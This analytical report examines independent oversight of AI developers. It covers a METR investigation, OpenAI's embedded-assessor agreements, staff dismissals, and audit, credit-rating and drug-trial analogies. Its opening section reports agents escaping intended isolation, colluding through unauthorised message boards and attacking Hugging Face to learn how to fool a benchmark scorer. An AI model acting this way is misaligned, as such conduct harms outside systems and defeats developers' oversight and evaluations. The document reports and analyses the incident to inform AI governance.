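While that pilot was under way, METR and Redwood were also investigating the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit a known vulnerability, with its usual safeguards reduced. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

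Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher under contract to METR worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They took no fee but used about $400,000 in free credits.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. Six closely matched questions METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question is sensible, but a yes would also help OpenAI by placing part of the blame on an unusual test.

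The agreed scope left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had penetrated its systems, and whether the company's investigation and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators could therefore describe in detail what the agents did to Hugging Face, but had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

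Access improved as the work went on. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work for it, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. It then invited the team back twice and supplied a second set of 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped the first and covered the agents that had used the main message board. METR thinks the broader data greatly strengthened the report.

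The extra days also let the investigators correct at least one misreading. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had been organising much of the work. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the team back, but the team had no right to return, and without the invitations it would have had to rely on the first two days.

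The investigators had other limits that money would not have removed. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and made inaccessible even to its own researchers. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, other copies of which had taken part in the incident. METR lists these agents' errors and biases among the limitations of its findings. To make the analysis possible, OpenAI gave the team access that an ordinary customer could hardly expect. It switched off Sol's cyber filters and raised the team's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

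OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, except for a high-level description of the scope and terms. It limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty, whereas the private version contained more than a hundred. The investigators paraphrased the others and marked them as paraphrases. They could state on the first page whether OpenAI had removed anything that mattered to their conclusions, and they reported that it had not, except where noted in the text. This gave readers more information than the October summary did.

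The investigators explain in a footnote how the relationship with OpenAI affected the report. METR needs good working relationships with developers, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They write that "these considerations impacted judgment calls" in the drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions.

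The admission confirms the warning by Brundage and colleagues that an unpaid evaluator may still write with the developer's reaction in mind. METR was partly acting in the public interest, since fewer invitations would mean the public learned less about such incidents. METR also deserves credit for disclosing this concern. But readers can't tell which judgements it affected, or how the report would have differed if METR had had a legal right to investigate.

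### The September pledges and the October dismissals

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators whether or not other developers did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would follow and give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

Ten days later OpenAI published its principles for such work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that assessors were to challenge the company's assumptions and reach their own conclusions, but that developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. Delaying publication makes sense when a finding would help an attacker. But if the developer has fixed everything by the time a report appears, the public may underestimate how bad the problem was.

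Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

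OpenAI says the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

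Nothing published so far settles the dispute, and the two accounts may both be partly true. An employee whose job is to explain internal systems to an evaluator handles sensitive information every day, so he and his employer could sincerely disagree about what he was allowed to share.

Whichever account is right, the dismissals may have made evaluators' work harder. The Hugging Face team spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and relied on them to understand how the company had assembled its data. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, but employees probably did become more careful after METR's main contact lost his job. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three also feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI did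 not do so, and METR was among the assessors it announced the following month.

### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It described them as the first phase of its embedded assessments and said they support its commitments under the White House accord on AI safety.

| Assessor | Task | Scope and access | Reporting |
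|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; agreed questions, models and periods | Two public reports |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | "Deep access" to models and systems, without further definition | Mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |
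| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access | Public, after redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment evaluations after training are good enough | Models, documents and researchers approved by OpenAI | Public, after redaction of confidential information |

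OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. In 2027, Transluce plans to examine how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). That would bring an outsider closer to the release decision than any of the other tasks.

None of the four tasks is a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's September principles included tests of whether safeguards stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, so such tests may come in a later phase. For now, the agreements add no outside evidence on how well OpenAI's models can attack computer systems.

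Unlike the others' work, Goodfire's is mainly for OpenAI itself. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an outsider who helps improve a training run is not in a good position to judge it afterwards.

Apollo has published the most detailed terms. OpenAI may withhold information from it because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold information merely for being unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that Apollo may speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, although it can suggest candidates. If an unauthorised employee approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee therefore can't report a problem discreetly through Apollo.

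Similarly, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information before publication, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish anything it learned from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so.

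Suppose an authorised engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in August. Apollo could check the records, but if August lies outside the agreed period, it may not have any, and would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report that the company had declined to attest to something relevant, and how this limited its conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing, but not that a monitor had been off for a week. The rule has a legitimate purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken and Apollo should not print hearsay as fact. But it also lets OpenAI block any true statement that Apollo can't prove from the material OpenAI has given it.

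By the end of November, no rules on conflicts of interest or cooling-off periods had emerged for any of the four agreements. A cooling-off period is a wait before someone may change employers. Charnock and colleagues list it as a way to protect the developer's intellectual property, and The Straits Times notes that developers worry about embedded staff taking secrets to a rival. To protect the assessor's independence as well, the wait would have to apply to jobs at the developer itself, so that someone could not spend four months examining OpenAI and then immediately join it.

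### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' scopes were very narrow. She said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". Korbak called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

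Mother Jones pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions. Apollo has also asked for employee-level access, including to data and logs that a developer might prefer to hide, and calls the pilot a first step. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but concluded that the agreements do not meet Altman's commitment.

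OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, argued that the company was giving them deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims.

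The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, because an employee does not need the company's approval to speak to each colleague. OpenAI has a better case for the pilot itself. A first pilot inside a company that fears leaks will probably start with restrictions, and access to training data and unfinished models is a real improvement on a few days of remote testing. The lack of an agreed standard is a weaker explanation for the restrictions, since OpenAI had METR's proposal and chose something narrower.

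Charnock and colleagues propose a stronger arrangement. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do comparable work, and could obtain anything else they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason for refusing. The assessment would be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The evaluators would keep editorial control, and the developer would have only a narrow right to redact. Serious concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. Apollo's agreement includes some of these terms, notably Apollo's right to publish its own conclusions and explain what is missing, but it ends after four months.

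No report from any of the four assessors had appeared by the end of November. Two weeks would have been too short to produce one, and Apollo had not announced when its four months would begin.

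## Does a financial interest change what assessors report?

Finding out how often conflicts of interest distort results requires comparing assessors' reports with the truth. Economists have done this for pollution audits, where a second team can repeat the measurement, and for credit ratings, where borrowers eventually repay or default.

### Four ways to a favourable report

A company that chooses its assessor can pick a lenient one. If ten evaluators differ in how hard they push a model and the developer always hires the one that pushes least, the published reports will be too reassuring even if every evaluator reports its findings honestly.

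The fear of losing repeat work or access affects an assessor who already has the job. METR acknowledged a similar pressure in its Hugging Face report, although it had taken no fee.

An assessor can also unknowingly favour whoever is paying. Suppose a model unexpectedly completes a simulated attack, and the assessor rightly checks the logs for cheating. If the assessor doesn't also check equally surprising failures for a broken tool or a badly set-up target, the remaining errors will mostly favour the developer. Penalties for dishonesty do little to prevent this, because the assessor believes the report.

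A developer can commission several evaluations and publish only the favorable results. This can mislead readers even if every assessor is impartial. Selective publication is a familiar problem in industry-funded drug trials.

### Publishing the best of five reports

Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, and each evaluation independently has a 20% chance of missing it. The developer commissions five evaluations and publishes the most favourable. The probability that all five find the capability is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the developer has about a 67% chance of getting at least one clean report, compared with 20% from a single evaluation.

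A reader who knows that the developer selected the report should give it much less weight. Suppose evaluations never raise false alarms and a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has the capability. A clean report from a single evaluation should reduce that estimate to about 17%. If the developer picked an identical report from five evaluations, the estimate should fall only to about 40%.

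The 67% figure depends on misses being independent, meaning that one evaluator's failure to find the capability makes the others no more likely to fail. But evaluators may use the same public tasks, work to the same deadline or face a model that hides its skill from all of them. The table shows how shared causes like these change the result. In its middle row, there is a 10% chance that a shared cause makes all five evaluators miss the capability, and each evaluator's total risk of a miss is still 20%.

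| Relation between misses | At least one clean report | All five reports clean |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 67% | 0.03% |
| Partly shared cause | 50% | 10% |
| One evaluator misses only if all do | 20% | 20% |

When evaluators miss a capability for the same reasons, the developer has less to choose from, but extra evaluations are also less useful. Four of the five evaluations add nothing if misses always coincide, whereas if misses are independent and the developer publishes all five reports, readers will almost certainly see at least one warning. Selective publication can also be a bigger problem than it is when misses are independent. For example, if there were always exactly one miss among the five evaluations, the developer would always have a clean report to publish.

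A developer can do this without five outside firms by running its own test with several token budgets or sets of tools and reporting one version. Those runs would share staff and methods, so their errors would probably overlap more than those of separate evaluators. A developer that wants to advertise a model's cyber skills could instead publish the most impressive run.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

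The strongest evidence that assessors respond to incentives comes from a study in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants there to submit yearly audits to the state regulator. The plants in the study hired and paid private auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants.

The scheme already had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors can't have taken all the required measurements for what they were paid.

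Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants in two industrial regions, of which they randomly placed 233 under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
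- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

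Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ran backchecks at a sample of plants still audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let them compare reported with actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the backchecks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to please a client would have no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so many auditors had probably skipped the measurement and written down a number that would attract no attention. That would have saved them money and pleased the client.

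Auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit. The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80% but didn't end them, since 39% of particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of backchecks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant if the plant was under the new rules, so better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain the whole improvement. The within-firm result is less certain for the gap between audit and backcheck readings, because the researchers had far fewer pairs of those readings. Chance alone would produce a difference in that gap at least as large about 12% of the time.

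Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations below that of the comparison group. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research network, J-PAL, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. In the journal article, however, the separate estimate for air is small and could easily be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the overall difference, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

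The reductions came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because better information changed what plants did mainly where the regulator was likely to act on it. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the excess was under half the limit.

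### Why the experiment can't settle who should pay

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They expected some of the changes to fail on their own. If a central pool pays but plants still choose their auditors, the plants can look for a lenient one. If the regulator assigns auditors but the fee doesn't cover the work, auditors will skip measurements. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can pocket a higher fee. Even if someone checks, a reputation for leniency remains valuable as long as plants choose their auditors.

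The Gujarat experiment does not prove that central payment works on its own, because checking and rewarding accuracy also seem to have had effects of their own. Two findings suggest this, though neither comes from random assignment. When the accuracy bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a steady decline. At plants under the old rules, auditors reported more accurately after a recent backcheck of one of their clients.

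Gujarat began assigning auditors at random statewide in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials choose who audits whom. India's national audit rules of 2025 bar auditors from having financial or other relationships with the industries they audit. But according to Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), the rules don't mention the conflict of interest created by how auditors are paid.

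The experiment also shows the importance of a second measurement. Another team can usually measure a plant's pollution again a few days later with the same equipment, but a cyber evaluation is harder to repeat. To check a claim that a model completed 3 of 10 attempts, a second evaluator would need the same model version, tools and token budget, and even then could honestly get 5.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, found that some auditors in Gujarat performed well despite the low general standard. These auditors seem to have earned more, although the estimates are imprecise, and their clients received fewer costly penalties from the regulator. A plant may pay extra for an auditor whom the regulator believes. Similarly, a developer may prefer a strict evaluator if it needs to convince governments or customers who can tell strict evaluators from lenient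 ones.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Investors used to pay for the ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the borrowers that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Because of the four-year gap, economists could compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P made the switch.

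*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, and it occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. This suggests that S&P was responding to the issuers that now paid it.

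A higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same change and found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. If so, some of the rise that Jiang and colleagues found may reflect better information, since an issuer that pays for a rating might tell the agency more about its business. The study is a serious counterexample to the idea that payment by the assessed party must make assessments worse.

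The evidence of inflated ratings is stronger for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which caused heavy losses for many investors in the 2008 financial crisis. A CDO pools loans or bonds and divides the income from them into tranches. Investors in the safest tranche are paid first, so it can earn an AAA rating even if the underlying loans don't deserve one. Rating agencies used statistical models to calculate how much of each CDO could be rated AAA, but the agencies could depart from the result.

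*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) examined 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) and found that a leading credit rating agency often made the AAA tranche larger than its main model implied. The usual features of a deal did not readily explain these adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. In a 2009 draft, the adjustments added an average of 12.1 percentage points to the share of a CDO rated AAA. In the fifth of deals where the model allowed the smallest AAA share, the adjustments raised that share from 42.6% to 69.4%.

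The draft also explains how an issuer could press for a better rating. The banks arranging CDOs had free access to the agencies' rating software, so they could often predict the model's result before asking for a rating. If they couldn't agree with an agency, they could pay a small fee to break the contract and potentially use a competitor, so an agency that stuck to its model risked losing the business.

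An agency might depart from its model for good reasons, so a comparison within one agency is better evidence. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared the department that rated new CDOs with the one that monitored them afterwards. The departments had different financial incentives, and the ratings department made more favourable assumptions. Neither changes in the underlying assets nor the market's collapse in 2007 explained the difference, and CDOs with more favourable initial assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later. The agency apparently had the information it needed to give stricter ratings.

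Researchers disagree about whether issuers shopped for lenient agencies or agencies lowered their standards to compete. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. This is consistent with shopping, since an issuer might have approached several agencies and used only the most favourable rating. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. It also found that agencies adjusted their results upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. The studies measure different outcomes, and both practices may have occurred. If agencies did lower their standards to match each other, a second rating would have offered investors little protection, because both agencies wanted the same customers.

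An assessor's owners, as well as its fees, seem to influence what it reports. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to bonds from companies in which these two shareholders had important investments. The difference grew with the size and duration of the investment. Paying for all ratings from a central fund would not have removed this ownership tie.

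S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over their part in the crisis. According to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), the settlements concerned inflated ratings of securities backed by home loans. A settlement is weaker evidence than a court's finding, but these settlements fit what the studies of CDOs found.

Changing who pays can also replace one bias with another. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants acted as raters working for investors. The client's position biased their ratings, but less when the rated company had sophisticated investors who could scrutinise the result. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that there is ample evidence that rating shopping inflates ratings, but denies that removing the incentive to inflate them would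 by itself make them more accurate.

### What financial auditors' mistakes can show

Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, is the usual warning about depending on a client. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Enron's collapse in 2001 wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions, and Andersen did not survive the scandal.

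The Andersen case shows that concern for its reputation does not always restrain a firm, even when its survival is at stake. The case can't show how much the consulting fees contributed, because nobody can observe what Andersen would have done without them. Koivula and Tlaie, who want AI companies to pay into a common fund for assessments, write that research on financial auditing shows such incentives "systematically bias findings toward management-friendly outcomes". Research on credit ratings, at least, has found more mixed results.

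Auditors may also misreport unintentionally. Max Bazerman and his co-authors argued in 1997 and 2002 that auditors find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If that were the whole explanation, better incentives would do little good. Duflo and colleagues treat their experiment partly as a test of this idea, and the auditors in Gujarat clearly responded to incentives. But writing down a reading without measuring anything is hardly an unconscious error, so the experiment provides little evidence about auditors who do all the work but interpret the results too favorably.

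The experiment with investor-paid raters more closely resembles cyber evaluation, because the participants had to exercise judgement, as evaluators do when they decide whether an attack that needed a hint counts as a success. The bias shrank under expert scrutiny, which suggests that readers who can check the reasoning may reduce an evaluator's bias even if the payment stays the same.

### Evidence from AI evaluations

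Selective reporting in AI is hard to measure from published documents. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding. Outsiders who get access to private information usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A researcher who collects every system card can count the results that developers reported but not the tests they ran and left out, and so cannot tell whether a published result was the only one or the best of several.

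Kalkar and colleagues give a plausible account of the incentives that arise when developers control testing, but they don't measure how that control affects findings. METR's admission shows that dependence can affect a report, and OpenAI's disclosure about sandbagging shows that a developer will sometimes publish bad news, but neither case is a controlled comparison.

A controlled study could test fairly cheaply whether evaluators unconsciously favor a client. Researchers could tell a random half of a large group of qualified evaluators that the developer is their client, then give everyone identical logs of a model's test on a cyber range and ask how dangerous the model is. If the two groups' average ratings differed by more than chance would produce, the difference would come from believing the developer was a client. But the evaluators would have no real contract to lose, so the study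 wouldn't measure how the fear of losing work or access affects their ratings.

To include that fear, researchers would need real evaluations with random assignment and a known right answer. They could train a model to have a skill that appears only under certain conditions, then see whether evaluators paid by the developer find it as often as those paid from a fund. The main obstacle would be sample size. The Gujarat experiment had hundreds of plants and 42 audit firms in its first year, and was still too small to separate the effects of its four changes. There are far fewer frontier developers, and the evaluators would probably guess that they were being tested.

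## How do drug trials guard against the sponsor's interest?

The company that hopes to sell a drug usually pays for the trials that test it, and often runs them too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 highly cited trials with industry sponsors (a sponsor is the company or institution responsible for a trial). Companies alone funded 303 of these trials, 329 had authors affiliated with industry, and in 123 only industry analysts worked on the data.

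Drug trials are therefore a poor example of testing by people with no stake in the result. They rely instead on rules about what a sponsor may do with its own trial, and on a regulator that examines the data before the drug goes on sale.

### The checks around a trial

Before a trial starts, the sponsor writes a protocol that sets out who can take part, what treatment they get, and the primary outcome, which is the measurement used to judge whether the drug worked. Suppose a company tests a useless drug on ten unrelated measurements, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one does is about 40%. If the company has to name one measurement beforehand, the chance of a false success stays at 5%.

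Sponsors also have to register their trials publicly, because a protocol that nobody else can see would not restrain them much. A 2007 US law requires sponsors to register many trials and submit the results, according to King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov*. Outsiders can then notice when a trial's results never appear, or when the published outcome differs from the registered one.

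During the trial, the main protection is blinding. Neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, so their hopes can't easily affect what they report. Many large trials also have a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians who, unlike the sponsor, can compare the treatment groups while the trial is running. They can recommend stopping the trial if the drug is harming people or has already clearly worked. The sponsor usually appoints and pays them, so their independence depends on having no other stake in the drug.

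The doctors who run a trial may own shares in the sponsor or receive fees from it. A company that applies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval must disclose these interests or certify that there are none. Disclosure doesn't remove the interests, but the FDA can use it to decide which results to check more closely. FDA inspectors can also visit trial sites and compare patients' records with the data the company submitted, much as the backcheckers in Gujarat repeated auditors' readings.

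The last check is the FDA's review. Its staff examine the evidence and write separate assessments of the medicine, chemistry, statistics and other aspects before deciding whether to approve the drug, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) explains. The sponsor has kept most of the six controls until then, since it chose who ran the trial, paid them and set the scope. But the FDA decides what happens as a result, and the company can't sell the drug if the agency is unconvinced.

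### What the sponsor's money still changes

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), written for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, pooled 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60% of other studies found that a product worked, about 76% of industry-sponsored studies would.

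Some of this difference may not come from bias, because companies may pay for trials mainly of drugs they already expect to work. The review could not randomly assign sponsors to drugs, so it cannot rule this out. Lundh and colleagues rate the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low, so their statement that sponsorship "leads to" favourable findings is a little too strong. They had only four papers on harms, too few to show a difference in either direction.

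In the review, industry studies were no worse than other studies at assigning patients to treatments, no more likely to report outcomes selectively, and better at blinding. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Sponsors probably influence a study before and after the measurement, for instance by choosing a weak rival treatment or by summarizing a modest benefit generously. A developer could similarly run a technically flawless cyber evaluation on targets it expects the model to fail against.

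### What the FDA knew and what doctors read

Some of the bias comes from trials that readers never see. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what medical journals published about them. Companies must report all their mid-stage and late-stage trials to the FDA to win approval, so its files include failed trials. An update with the same main title (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants.

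| Drugs approved | The FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–2002 | Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| 1987–2002 | Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| 2008–2013 | Positive | 15 | 15 | – | 0 |
| 2008–2013 | Negative | 15 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

In published trials of the older drugs, 94% appeared to have succeeded, while the FDA's figure was 51%. The journals also exaggerated the drugs' average benefit by 32%. A failed trial could appear successful if its results section opened with another measurement that had come out well, which a fixed primary outcome should prevent.

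Every one of the antidepressants still beat a placebo when the researchers included the unpublished trials, according to Psychiatric News. The study could not show whether companies never submitted the failed trials or journals rejected them. But the FDA was not misled in the way doctors were. *In the Literature* (2009), a column in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, notes that FDA reviewers have access to all the data, while the doctors who prescribe the drugs do not. The same companies had paid for the trials in both cases, so the FDA's protection came from seeing all of them.

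Reporting had improved by the time of the newer drugs. The share of negative trials that journals reported accurately rose from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration of the average benefit fell to about a fifth. Registration may have helped, since all 22 of the newer trials with a registration number were published and none of the six unpublished trials had one. This evidence is only suggestive, because five of those six were failed trials of the same drug, vilazodone, whose two successful trials were published. Registration also didn't ensure honest reporting, since the two failed trials that journals presented as successes were both registered.

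Many sponsors still don't report their results. According to the FDA (2026), 29.6% of trials that are very likely subject to the US reporting rules and past their deadline have no results on the public register. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for more than 3,000 trials. The FDA's commissioner at the time accused companies of suppressing bad results, but the 29.6% figure doesn't show why results are missing. Some of these trials had public funding, and some of the missing results may have appeared in journals.

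Weak enforcement is a likely reason. The law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013, eight formal notices and no fines. Perhaps most recipients complied after the first letter, but the warnings are few compared with the 3,000 trials in this year's reminders, and a sponsor that would rather not publish a failure has faced little risk of a penalty.

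### Drug companies pay for much of their own regulator's work

Since 1992, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) has allowed the FDA to charge companies for reviewing their drugs. These fees covered 7% of the review programme's costs in the 1993 financial year. By 2025 they covered 77%, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* gives a lower figure of 69.2% for 2024, which is the fees' share of the FDA's whole budget for regulating human drugs.

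Several safeguards keep an individual company from buying FDA approval. The company can't choose its reviewers. It pays the application fee when it applies, before the FDA reaches a decision, and the money goes into a common pool that also supports inspections. About 80% of the intended fee revenue comes from annual charges on drugs already on the market. The FDA sets its rates each year to reach a revenue target, so approving another drug mostly spreads the same total over more products instead of raising more money. The FDA also can't collect any fees unless public spending on reviews meets a minimum set by Congress.

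The industry as a whole has more influence. Every five years, its representatives negotiate privately with the FDA over what the agency will do in return for user fees, including how quickly it will review applications. Negotiating the next agreement took 127 sessions, according to Orelli (2026) in *BIO 2026*. *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* reports that patients, consumer groups and academics have had separate meetings with the FDA since 2003. Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service.

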